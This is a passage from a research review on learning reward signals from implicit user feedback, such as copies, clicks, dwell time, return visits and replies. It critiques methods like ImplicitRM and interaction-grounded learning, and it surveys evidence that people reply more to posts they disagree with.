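| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the best R² on all three, though SelectMix, a competing method, had lower average absolute error on the first two. Most of the improvement over the naive method came from no longer treating silence as rejection, which several older methods also avoid. The advantage was larger when more feedback was missing. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than the naive method's when the simulated log recorded a tenth of the good responses, and about 0.10 higher when it recorded nine tenths. The gains also appeared with other underlying language models, for instance from 0.479 to 0.755 with Qwen3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF.

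The researchers then used the reward models to train two chatbots to refuse harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on the HarmBench test was 0.838 after training with the naive reward model, 0.906 with the best competitor, and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. Another language model assigned the scores and counted refusals as safe, so the scores do not measure whether the chatbots remained useful.

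The simulation tested the method under easier conditions than real logs are likely to present. According to the paper's appendix, a simulated user acts with probability 1 after a good response and 0.5 after a bad one, and the researchers then hide good labels at random until they reach the desired proportion. Every good response therefore has the same chance of being logged as a copy. But the method is promoted mainly for cases where these chances differ, as they do between factual answers and casual conversation.

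Wang and colleagues froze the network that estimates t, and R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. They took this as evidence of uneven propensities, but freezing the network would lower R² even if all the propensities were equal, as long as its untrained estimates were wrong.

### When the recorded action is an objection

ImplicitRM assumes that a recorded action means approval, which fits copying better than replying. Wang and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and mention misclicks as an example of noise that future work could handle.

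Hostile replies are a more serious problem than misclicks, because they collect on the very items people object to. If the log recorded replies to posts instead of copies, ImplicitRM would put all 18 repliers in the example into the positive-and-active group with certainty. The method estimates probabilities only for people who did not react, so no later step could lower that weight. The correct weight for each reply, before anyone reads it, is:

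A × a / (A × a + O × o) = 0.006 / 0.018 = 1/3

A designer could add a fifth group to the method for people who object and reply, but its size depends on O and o, which brings back the problem of the unknown reaction rates. The simulations could not have shown any of this because no simulated user left a recorded reaction to a bad response.

### Whether preference and propensity can trade places

Even where the premise holds, the log gives only the product of p and t. The contribution of one response to the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, is:

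Y × log(p × t) + (1 − Y) × log(1 − p × t)

A copying rate of 30% fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.5 as well as it fits p = 0.5 and t = 0.6, or p = 1 and t = 0.3. Swapping the two networks' outputs for every response would not change the likelihood.

The training procedure does not break this tie. Exchanging p and t turns the positive-and-passive probability into the negative-and-active one and swaps the two networks' losses. The networks have the same size and input, and differ only in their names and random starting values. Wang and colleagues impose no condition that would determine which is which.

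The simulations may have gone well because every good response had the same chance of being recorded as a copy. In that case, the copying rate already ranks responses correctly, and so does any p that rises with it. Even if both networks learned the same function, each would equal the square root of the copying rate, and p would still rank the responses correctly. But p would not rank them correctly in a log that mixes factual answers with casual conversation, because good responses of the two kinds are not equally likely to be copied.

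Statisticians have studied this problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data, where some examples carry a positive label and the rest carry none. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022), Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues assume that the probability that an example is positive and the probability that a positive example is labelled (the propensity) are both logistic functions, S-shaped curves applied to a weighted sum of the example's features. They prove that the product of the two probabilities then determines both sets of weights "up to an interchange", so the data can identify the two curves but not which one is the propensity. To tell them apart, they assume that the weights for the first probability, here approval, are larger in total than those for the propensity.

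*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) keeps that assumption and adds a procedure that handles the two curves differently. In each round, the procedure selects the unlabelled examples most likely to be positive, uses them to estimate the propensity, and then re-estimates the quantity of interest. On 20 datasets, it did as well as earlier methods or better.

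For a chatbot, the size condition would mean that approval depends more strongly on the features of a conversation than the habit of copying does. Wang and colleagues' example suggests the opposite, since whether people copy depends heavily on whether they asked a factual question. If so, applying the condition would swap the labels on the approval and copying curves. Their networks are also far more flexible than a logistic function, so the proof would not cover them.

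Another solution is to find examples whose status is certain. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, lists several assumptions of this kind, including that some set of examples is entirely positive. If every user approves of a certain set of answers, the copying rate within that set is the propensity. When propensities vary, such certainty at every level of propensity is sufficient, according to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018). A chatbot company would need answers that users certainly like in every kind of conversation that has its own copying habits, such as factual or casual ones. Paid raters or surveys could help find these answers, but the company would then be relying on more than the log.

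### Interaction-grounded learning

Interaction-grounded learning tries to infer a hidden reward from several kinds of reaction at once. In the original version, *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), the system chooses an action and observes feedback, but never sees whether the reward was 0 or 1. The method assumes that the feedback depends only on the reward. In a social feed, this would mean that all users express satisfaction in the same way about all posts. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the feedback also depend on the action, which in a feed is the post shown.

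Differences between people matter more in recommendation. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) allows users to have their own habits, as long as they apply them to all content. The paper also reports that two reward states were too few. Most people ignore most items, so strong dislike is about as rare as strong liking, and a system with two states cannot tell them apart. On logs from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, the two-state version got about 34% more dislikes and about 5% fewer likes than the existing system.

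The three-state version has rewards of 1 for satisfied, 0 for indifferent and −1 for dissatisfied. It first identifies reactions that are not indifferent by measuring how well a reaction predicts which item the user saw. Suppose the system shows each of ten items 10% of the time, and a user is indifferent more than half the time. An indifferent reaction can then raise the probability that the user saw any one item to at most 20%, because that probability is no more than 10% divided by the share of cases in which the user is indifferent. If a reaction raises the probability that the user saw item 3 to 35%, the system classifies it as not indifferent.

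This step does not reveal whether the user was pleased or annoyed. To tell the two apart, the designer has to name a "definitely negative" signal, such as a dislike, that satisfied users never give and dissatisfied users sometimes do. The designer also has to set the probability α that a dissatisfied user gives it. The system then assigns −1/α to each such signal and 1 to every other reaction it has classed as not indifferent.

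Whether the system learns to show an item or avoid it can depend on α, which, like the objectors' reply rate, is not in the log. Suppose one in five dissatisfied users presses "dislike" and the other four skip the item in a way the system recognises as something other than indifference. With α = 0.2, the dislike scores −5 and the skips score 4 in total. The sum is −1, so the system learns to avoid the item. If the designer wrongly sets α to 0.5, the dislike scores only −2, the sum is +2, and the system learns to show the item more.

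When the signal and α are suitable, the method can learn what an ambiguous reaction means. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, an earlier workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, simulated users who expressed 80% of their dissatisfaction by skipping and 20% by pressing "dislike". The three-state version learned to treat skips as negative, though it took longer when dislikes were rarer. The two-state version alternated between optimising for satisfied users and optimising for dissatisfied ones.

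A second simulation used real Facebook posts from five American news outlets, with the angry reaction as the negative signal. A system that Maghakian and colleagues trained to maximise comments increased dissatisfaction among readers of three of the outlets, while the three-state version consistently chose posts that readers enjoyed. The researchers had inferred which posts pleased which readers from aggregate reaction counts, so the simulation did not test the systems against users' own judgements.

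In the production logs, the three-state version performed about as well as the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. It received 7% more dislikes, but the 95% interval ran from 25% fewer to 27% more. In a separate comparison, it received clearly fewer dislikes than a system that maximised clicks. That is encouraging, but dislikes are a weak test for a method that can use them as its negative signal. They also leave out objections made in other ways.

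*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) presents the first algorithms for this personalised setting whose average shortfall from the best available policy provably shrinks towards zero. These guarantees still need assumptions about how feedback relates to the reward, because the problem cannot be solved without any. Maghakian and colleagues also assume that each reaction from a given user always comes from the same state.

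That last assumption holds for a user who replies only to argue, or one who replies only to friends, but fails for anyone who does both. The assumption that users treat all content alike is also doubtful, since someone may argue with political posts but silently scroll past a bad recipe. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge both problems, noting that accidental reactions of every kind occur in their production data and that feedback can depend on the content.

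### Return visits as evidence of value

A different approach ignores reactions and looks at whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, distinguish utility, which serves a user's long-term goals, from what they call moreishness, the pull of content that people consume on impulse. They assume that both make a user return, but that the effect of moreishness fades faster. The expected rate of visits at a given moment is:

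rate = μ + Σ [m × β₁ × e^(−β₁s) + u × β₂ × e^(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over the user's past visits, and s is the time since each one. The constant μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. For each visit, m and u measure how moreish and how useful the content was for this user, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 in most of their experiments. If a visit was equally moreish and useful, with m = u = 0.25, moreishness at first adds 1.0 to the rate and utility adds 0.25. One unit of time later, moreishness adds 0.018 and utility adds 0.092, five times as much.

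Visit records can be used to separate the two effects because they follow different patterns over time. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the parameters are identifiable if the two effects fade at different rates and the content shown over time is varied enough. They also assume that the platform already has a numerical description of each item, and that what it shows does not depend on when the user previously visited. A feed like X's is unlikely to meet the last condition because it uses a person's recent likes and replies to choose the next posts.

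The proof shows that there are two components, but labelling them again requires an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues identify the component that fades more slowly as utility by assuming that β₂ is smaller than β₁. They do not model long-term addiction, in which people keep returning regardless of their experience. Similarly, a user who returns for weeks to post hostile replies would raise the slow component, and the model would assign utility to the posts that started the argument.

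All the experiments used visits simulated from the model itself. The errors in the two user profiles were very high when the rates of fading were equal, and fell as the rates moved apart. Picking items by estimated utility gave the simulated user close to the highest utility possible in the setup, whereas picking them by engagement gave almost half the maximum once moreishness and utility conflicted even slightly. But the experiment on rates of fading used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits for a single user. At ten visits a day, a real person would need about 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which assumes that a platform can recognise them before it knows what they value.

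## Studies that check search and reading behaviour against users' judgements

Logs don't include reaction rates. To find them, researchers record what people do and separately collect judgements of the results, from the users or from outside judges. Much of this work comes from web search, where the main signals are clicks and reading time.

### Clicks as comparisons

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eye movements while they answered ten questions with Google, to find out what people look at before they click (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*). Five questions asked for a particular website, and five for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The first phase used Google's own order and produced usable eye data from 29 students. The second produced usable data from 16, of whom six saw Google's order, five saw the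 top two results swapped, and five saw all the results on the page in reverse order. None of the students suspected that anyone had altered the results.

In the first phase, students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Google might have put the better result on top, so the researchers asked other people to rank the results' summaries by how promising they looked. On unaltered pages where these judges preferred the first result, students clicked the first alone 19 times and the second alone once. Where the judges preferred the second, students still clicked the first alone 5 times and the second alone twice. On swapped pages where the judges thought the top result was worse, students clicked it alone 10 times and the second alone 7 times. The counts are small, but they suggest that students trusted the ranking more than their own comparison. Later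 click models represent this as trust bias.

Students who saw the reversed pages looked at more results and clicked further down, at an average rank of 4.0 instead of 2.7, so relevance did influence them. But they also chose less relevant results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the chosen result ranked 3.27 on average in the judges' order, compared with 2.67 on the other pages. A click may therefore mean only that a result was the best of a poor selection.

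For both reasons, Joachims and colleagues proposed treating a click as a sign that the user preferred that result to the ones they had skipped above it. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, the third is probably better than the second, and the fifth better than the second and fourth. The clicks don't show whether any of these results is good. The eye-tracking data support this interpretation, because students usually looked at the results above the one they chose. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. They had looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time.

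In the first phase, 81% of these inferred preferences agreed with the judges, compared with 50% for random guessing. When two judges both had a preference, they agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The method did about as well on the swapped and reversed pages. When the judges assessed the full web pages instead of the summaries, the method agreed with them 78% of the time, and they agreed with each other 86% of the time.

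An alternative rule, which prefers a clicked result to an unclicked one just below it, scored 84% in the first phase. But Google had already placed the better results higher, so the rule would have scored 62% even if users had blindly clicked the top result every time. When the results were shown in reverse order, the rule scored only 70%. Users' behaviour can therefore match judges' assessments partly because both match the existing ranking.

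None of these students had a reason to click something they resented, so the agreement with the judges may not carry over to social feeds.

### How long a reader stays

A popular rule counts a click as satisfied if the user stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. This rule goes back to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005). Fox, Karnawat and colleagues gave people at a workplace a browser that recorded their activity and asked them to rate pages and whole search sessions. The ratings were associated with behaviour, but the best predictions of ratings for individual pages combined several signals, including how the user left the page.

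Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, tested how well dwell time alone predicts a user's satisfaction with a click. They sampled 7,500 queries from ten days of a large search engine's logs. For each click, judges looked at the page and at the searches before and after the click, then estimated the user's satisfaction. The judges rated 83% of clicks as satisfied. The researchers kept 3,204 clicks, half satisfied and half not, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

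Predictions from dwell time alone were correct for 56.8% of these clicks. A model that used the topic, the page's reading level and some properties of the query, but not the dwell time, reached 73.7%. Adding the raw dwell time raised this to 74.2%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Forty seconds can be a long visit to a recipe but a short one to a medical article. When the model also compared each visit with the times typical of satisfied and dissatisfied users on similar pages, accuracy rose to 80.7%.

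To estimate those typical times, Kim and colleagues used another 91,000 clicks that they labelled automatically, counting a click as dissatisfied if the user then reworded the search. On easy pages, satisfied users outnumbered dissatisfied ones only among visits longer than about 160 seconds. This threshold was about 175 seconds for moderately difficult pages and over 200 for difficult ones. It was also higher for technical topics than for shopping.

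Dissatisfied users also stayed longer on harder pages. Their most common dwell time was about 30 seconds on moderately difficult pages and over 50 seconds on difficult ones, so many of these users would have passed the 30-second test. One user spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms and, according to the judges, left dissatisfied. Another found out what to serve with chicken parmesan in 19 seconds.

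We can be less confident in the exact thresholds than in the differences between pages. Rewording a search is a crude sign of dissatisfaction, since satisfied users may reword a search to learn more and dissatisfied users may give up. The researchers also used equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks. In ordinary search traffic, most clicks satisfy the user, so satisfaction would become the better guess after a shorter visit.

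Kim and colleagues' results are evidence that a hard page can lengthen an unsatisfying visit. Confusion may be part of the reason, because a reader who cannot follow a page might reread it. Offence probably lengthens some visits too. The study measured the difficulty of the text, but not whether readers understood it or were offended by it.

Designers of recommender systems have nevertheless used dwell time to personalise what people see. Kim and colleagues mention a 2013 method that treated long visits to social media content as "pseudo votes". In 2014, Yi and colleagues at Yahoo used the time people spent on articles as a sign of how relevant the articles were to each reader, after adjusting for differences between devices and contexts.

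### Leaving without a click

A user who clicks nothing may have found the answer on the results page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) called this good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. Someone who searches for the weather in New York, reads the forecast above the results and closes the page has succeeded, but a system that learns from clicks would count the search as a failure.

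The three Google researchers examined 3,600 searches from the United States, Japan and China that users had followed with neither a click nor another search for 24 hours. They first asked whether an ideal results page could have answered each query:

| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These percentages are upper limits and include doubtful cases. When Li and colleagues looked at the pages Google had returned, they judged that about 70% of the potentially answerable mobile queries, and 56% of those on PCs, had clearly or possibly received an answer. A search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York, for instance, could have been answered on the results page but was not. The researchers had no access to the users, so they had to judge what people probably wanted.

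Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, asked 60 people to search on phones for answers that a results page could provide, such as the score of a recent game, and to rate their satisfaction after each task. Of the 607 searches, 576 led to no click, yet users rated their satisfaction 4 or 5 out of 5 on 194 of the 274 tasks. The researchers had chosen tasks that people were likely to complete without clicking, so the high satisfaction rate is a poor guide to ordinary searches, but it confirms that people can be satisfied without a click.

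The time users spent on the results page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction. A long stay could mean they were reading a useful answer or still looking for one. Swiping further down the page correlated weakly with lower satisfaction (−0.10). Williams and colleagues could distinguish good from bad abandonment with 75% accuracy by combining many such signals, including how long each answer was visible.

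### More activity without more satisfaction

Training a system on users' behaviour may also change that behaviour. Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, examined this on MovieLens, a film recommendation website. They randomly assigned volunteers to six recommenders and analysed the 1,508 who had joined at least a month earlier, about 250 for each recommender.

One recommender ranked films by the rating it predicted the user would give. Another ranked them by the probability that the user would take a positive action, which could be rating the film at least 4 stars out of 5, clicking for details or adding it to a wishlist. Negative actions were rating the film 3.5 stars or lower and clicking "not interested".

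| Measure | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Further recommendation pages viewed per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Training on actions roughly doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page, but it raised the rate of negative actions even more. On the further pages, the negative rate rose from 17.5% to 33.0%. These differences in activity were all statistically significant, but the difference in satisfaction was not. A designer who looked only at page views and positive actions would have seen a large improvement, though users did not clearly report one.

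The satisfaction result is based on only about 60 answers per recommender, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. The negative category is also broad because it includes 3.5 stars, a rating many people would give to a film they quite liked. Still, across all the recommenders, users who viewed more recommendation pages tended to be less satisfied. Zhao and colleagues interpret this extra browsing as effort, although dissatisfied users may browse more because they have not yet found a film.

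A third recommender, which combined predicted ratings with predicted actions, kept most of the extra front-page activity without significantly increasing the number of further pages people viewed. Negative actions remained almost as frequent, at 4.9% of front-page views. Another recommender learned from whether users returned within a week, much as Agarwal and colleagues later proposed using return visits to infer utility. It did not significantly increase returns, and its average satisfaction score of 2.62 was the lowest of the six, though not significantly below the rating-based system's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their simple model may have missed other reasons why people return.

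### Watching something unwanted

The dwell-time problem also arises with online video, because people often start a video before they know whether they want it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "tolerance" for cases where initial curiosity leads someone to continue with content they turn out not to want. The researchers studied it with two surveys, existing logs and live tests.

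The surveys ran on a Chinese website for software developers. The first received 6,644 responses, 5,556 of them valid, and the second received 3,864, with 2,879 valid. In the first, 88% agreed that skimming a video, or speeding it up and watching much less than usual, suggests a lack of real interest. For shopping, 90% said the same of opening a product page without buying the product or saving it for later. In the second survey, 59% reported frustration or a sense of wasted time after exploring something at length and finding it uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually leave the platform if this kept happening.

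These answers are weaker evidence than ratings of particular videos would be. The questions described a behaviour and asked whether it meant disinterest, which may have encouraged people to agree. People also often don't do what they predict they will, such as leave a platform.

Zou and colleagues examined logs from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou. On both, users who showed more signs of tolerance in one week were more likely to become less active the next. The Taobao result has another possible explanation, because the study used clicks without a purchase or save to measure tolerance and total clicks to measure activity. Someone who clicks unusually often one week will probably click less the next, whatever they thought of the products. The Kuaishou measure, the share of each video that a user watched, avoids most of this problem.

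The live tests took place on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users. Its ranking model had treated every click as a positive example. In the tests, a click counted as fully positive only if the user watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. For two of the four test groups, the researchers labelled the remaining clicks negative. For the other two, they kept those clicks positive but gave them less weight the further the share watched fell below the user's average. Each test group had 80,000 users, and the tests ran for seven days alongside a control group of similar size.

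| Group | Shorter views counted as | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Negative | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Negative | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weakly positive | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weakly positive | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Retention, the share of users who came back the next day, rose on average in all four groups, while time on the platform fell in three. Zou and colleagues conclude that the new labels reduced wasted time. That would explain both changes, but the gains in retention are small compared with the daily variation. Retention rose on 21 of the 28 test days, and the daily change ranged from a fall of 1.82% to a rise of 2.70%. The researchers also did not ask users whether they were more satisfied, and people may return out of habit.

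If the pattern holds, more watch time does not always mean that people are more likely to come back. That would still not show whether someone liked a video they watched for a long time. Under the new labels, a video that someone watched to the end in disgust would still count as fully positive, and one that answered a question in its first ten seconds could count as negative.

### Using the results on another product

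Studies like these can supply the missing reaction rates, but a signal's meaning also depends on how many people are satisfied.

Suppose that 80% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users stay on a page for at least 30 seconds. If 83% of clicks satisfy the user, as in the search sample that Kim and colleagues used, then 91% of these long visits come from satisfied users. At the same rates, the figure would fall to 67% on a product that satisfies only half its users. If 80% of the dissatisfied users on that product also stayed at least 30 seconds, because they were arguing, it would fall to 50%, and a long visit would no longer help distinguish satisfied users from dissatisfied ones.

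Two products may also measure the same behaviour differently. The search engine in that sample recorded dwell time as the interval between a click and the user's next click or search, which can include time spent away from the page. Software on the user's device can observe more. Kim's team compared the two approaches in *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (2014) and noted that the estimate depends on the available information. A dwell-time threshold based on one kind of record may therefore be wrong for the other.

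*Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* reports that searchers also differ in how they behave when they are satisfied and when they are not. Models for individuals or groups of searchers predicted satisfaction better than a single model for everyone. This makes it risky to generalise from the people in these studies, who included Cornell undergraduates, phone users mostly from computer science backgrounds and readers of a website for developers.

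Williams and colleagues supplemented their users' own ratings with outside judgements of 3,895 searches from real logs. The first two judges to assess each search agreed only 73% of the time on whether the user had been satisfied. A system calibrated on outside judgements would learn what observers infer about satisfaction, including their mistakes.

A measurement of how much approval users' actions express can go out of date when the ranking changes, even within one product. On MovieLens, the ratio of front-page views with a positive action to those with a negative action was 3.7 to 1 under the recommender trained on ratings and 2.8 to 1 under the one trained on actions. An engineer who made this measurement under the first recommender, then used actions to train the second, would have overestimated how much approval the new actions expressed.

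## Experiments on how people respond to posts they disagree with

People seldom click a search result to argue with it, but on social media they can reply to a post directly. Three research teams have tested whether disagreeing with a post makes people more or less likely to react to it. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the teams measured different actions.

### The confrontation effect

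Psychologists have long found that people prefer information that supports their views. Daniel Mochon of Tulane University and Janet Schwartz of Duke University noticed that opponents nevertheless dominate many political threads online. They investigated why in six studies, reported in their 2024 paper "The confrontation effect".

The researchers first bought Facebook advertisements that took a liberal or conservative position on gun control, Obamacare or President Trump, and targeted both liberal and conservative users. More than 500,000 Americans saw their political posts, according to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*. On all three topics, people engaged more with posts they opposed. Liberals, for example, were more likely to engage with posts supporting Trump than with posts criticising him. According to Mochon, users were in some cases four times as likely to engage with content they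 disagreed with (Dolan, *The confrontation effect revealed*, 2024).

The people who saw the opposing posts on Facebook may have been unusually argumentative, because Facebook decides which members of an audience see an ad partly by predicting who will engage. Donati and Song (2026) describe the same problem with their own ads in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*.

Experiments with recruited participants avoid this problem. In one, 1,001 people read a tweet for vegetarianism and another against it, and were more likely to comment on the one that conflicted with their own diet. In another, 802 people read tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Some could comment, and others could ask to see more from the same account. Disagreement made people more likely to comment but less likely to ask for more. A feed that responds to a hostile comment with similar posts may therefore show users posts they would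 have turned down if asked.

Mochon and Schwartz attribute the effect to outrage, which they define as a combination of anger and disgust, according to the journal's newsletter, OBHDP (2024). They tested this explanation in three ways:

- On Facebook, opponents engaged more with gun-control posts that called for action than with posts that only gave information.
- Among 803 participants, disagreement increased commenting on vaccines but not on smartphone brands.
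- Among 400 people who read tweets from Joe Biden or Donald Trump, commenting on a tweet they disagreed with reduced their outrage, compared with people who had no chance to comment.

All three results fit the explanation, but none of the tests changed outrage alone. A call to action gives opponents more to dispute, and people may have more to say about vaccines than about phones. The last experiment shows that commenting can relieve outrage, so it is plausible, but not established, that people comment for that reason.

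### Replies in a discussion forum

Buder, Zimmermann and Buttliere (2023), in *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias*, studied replies more closely. In their first experiment, 96 German students read 24 invented comments for and against alternative medicine, a subject of heated debate in Germany. For each comment, the students said whether they wanted to reply and, if so, wrote the reply. The researchers measured conflict as the distance between a student's attitude and the comment's position:

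conflict = |attitude − position|

Both terms are measured in standard deviations. Each additional unit of conflict raised the odds of a reply by 35%. Students replied to about 24% of the comments on average, and a 35% rise in the odds would bring that to about 30%. Two coders rated all 553 replies. The greater the conflict, the more the reply argued against the comment, so the students were not writing to say that it had persuaded them.

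In the second experiment, 58 students rated how much they wanted to read more about each comment and 60 rated how much they wanted to reply, both on a four-point scale. Each unit of conflict lowered the wish to read more by 0.27 points and raised the wish to reply by 0.20. The effect on replies was strongest for comments that students considered poor and disappeared for those they considered good.

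The third experiment varied how many of the other comments agreed with the student. Students in the majority were more inclined to answer opponents than students who saw a balanced discussion. Students in the minority seemed less inclined, but the main analysis included only 20 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, the same user's replies could contain more objections in a forum where most people agree with the user than in one where most disagree.

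The average effect of conflict on replying across the three experiments was small, at 0.16 standard deviations. All the participants were students, most were women, and only the first experiment required them to write anything. Participants were also asked about every comment in turn, whereas people scrolling through a feed ignore nearly everything.

### Reading, liking and sharing on a copy of a feed

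In *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built a copy of a social media site to measure reading separately from public reactions. Participants had two minutes to scroll through either 100 real tweets from British parliamentary candidates or 120 from US senators. Half the tweets leaned left and half leaned right, and each participant saw them in a different random order. The site cut off each tweet after about 100 characters. Participants could click "Read more" to see the rest, or click "Like" or "Share". The main analysis included 2,257 people in the British study and 421, 382 and 236 in the three American ones.

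For each action, the researchers estimated how strongly a person's politics predicted which side's tweets they acted on:

log-odds of the action = b + g × (ideology × right) + person + post

Here ideology is the person's position on a left–right scale in standard deviations, and "right" is 1 for a right-leaning tweet and 0 for a left-leaning one. The constant b allows some actions to be more common than others. The last two terms account for people who click a lot and tweets that appeal to everyone. A g of zero would mean that ideology did not predict which side's tweets a person acted on.

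| Sample | Read more | Like | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UK | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| US, representative panel | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| All four studies combined | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In the combined results, being one standard deviation further to the right politically raised a person's odds of expanding a right-leaning tweet, rather than a left-leaning one, by about 8%. It nearly doubled the odds for likes and shares.

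The gap could be smaller on a real platform. Names, pictures and earlier replies often make a post's politics obvious, and people might then skip more of the posts they oppose. Participants here had to judge each post by its first 100 characters alone.

Barrie and colleagues found that engagement follows ideology, but by "engagement" they mean only likes and shares. Their site had no reply button, so this finding does not contradict the confrontation effect.

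### Comments and approval on Facebook and Reddit

Donati and Song advertised progressive posts about racial justice to about 135,000 Facebook users and recorded both comments and emoji reactions, which are a sign of approval. Strongly Republican areas produced 1.3 comments and 7.5 reactions per 100 people reached, compared with 0.8 comments and 10 reactions in strongly Democratic areas. Supportive comments stayed at about 0.3 per 100 people everywhere, so the additional comments in Republican areas were not supportive. About 75% of comments in Republican areas took a conservative position, as did about 55% in Democratic areas. The areas also differ in other ways, such as age, so politics may not explain the whole difference.

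Oswald and Bright (2021), in *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, analysed more than 50,000 posts in a Reddit forum for climate sceptics. Posts that supported the scientific consensus had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) about 70% lower than posts that agreed with the forum. Yet they received 77% more comments, or twice as many in a sample of 3,000 posts that the researchers classified by hand. A system that ranked posts by number of comments would favour the posts this community scored lower.

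The researchers also compared the number of positive and negative words in the forum's comments and found no difference in tone between replies to opposing posts and replies to agreeable ones. A system that looked for angry words might therefore miss much of the disagreement. People who commented on opposing posts were about 21% more likely to post again than people who commented on agreeable ones, which supports the earlier objection to treating return visits as evidence of value.

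### Which actions express agreement

Together, these studies suggest the following pattern:

| Action | Relation to agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Like or supportive emoji | More common with agreement | Barrie and colleagues; Donati and Song |
| Share without adding a comment | More common with agreement | Barrie and colleagues |
| Follow an account or ask for more | More common with agreement | Mochon and Schwartz; Buder and colleagues |
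| Dislike | More common with disagreement | Buder and colleagues |
| Reply or comment | Often more common with disagreement on divisive topics | Mochon and Schwartz; Buder and colleagues; Oswald and Bright |
| Expand a shortened post | Only weakly related | Barrie and colleagues |

Reading appears in two rows because the studies measured different things. Buder's students saw the whole comment before saying whether they wanted to read more about it, so their answer was close to a request for similar material. Barrie's participants clicked "Read more" to find out what a tweet said, which someone may do out of curiosity, whichever side the author is on.

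Clicks on the Facebook advertisements are harder to interpret. Dolan describes Mochon and Schwartz's measure as clicks and comments, whereas Tulane University describes it as comments and reactions. The result agrees with the table if people mostly clicked to comment, but conflicts with Barrie's finding if they opened opposing posts more often just to read them. Reactions would complicate the result further, because Facebook's menu includes an angry face as well as a heart.

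The evidence on replies is also less uniform than the table suggests. Yu, Gil-López and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement With Social Media Posts in Experimental and Naturalistic Settings*, showed 424 American Facebook users a mock page with a news article about gun control and one comment beneath it. About 40% of participants replied to the comment, whether or not they agreed with it. But a comment they disagreed with did not make them angrier, so the result is compatible with the view that outrage, more than disagreement itself, leads people to reply. Participants also had to stay on the page for at least 90 seconds with little else to do, which may have prompted replies from people who would normally scroll past.

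In a second study, Yu and colleagues examined Twitter threads from around the 2014 vote on Catalan independence. Of 1,213 replies from users with a clear position, 874 came from the same side as the original author and 339 from the other side. These counts don't rule out the confrontation effect, because Twitter users are more likely to see posts from people they agree with. If 900 supporters and 100 opponents see a post, and 1% of the supporters and 3% of the opponents reply, the post receives nine replies from supporters and three from opponents, even though opponents are three times as likely to reply.

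The experiments estimate how disagreement changes a person's chance of replying, but a designer looking at a log needs to know what share of the replies are objections. That share also depends on who saw the post, as in the earlier model of approving and objecting viewers.

### Beyond British and American politics

The effect also appeared outside party politics, with vegetarianism in the United States and alternative medicine in Germany, but the researchers chose these topics because people argue about them. The smartphone experiment suggests that disagreement has less effect when the subject is less important, and engagement with sports or fashion does reflect interest, according to Tulane University's summary of the research. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) points out that most social media use is not political. A designer who gave every reply a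 negative weight would therefore penalise many posts whose replies are friendly.

Results from Britain and the United States may also apply poorly to countries where politics divides along other lines. Barrie and colleagues placed everyone on a single left–right scale, which would poorly predict who agrees with whom about Catalan independence.

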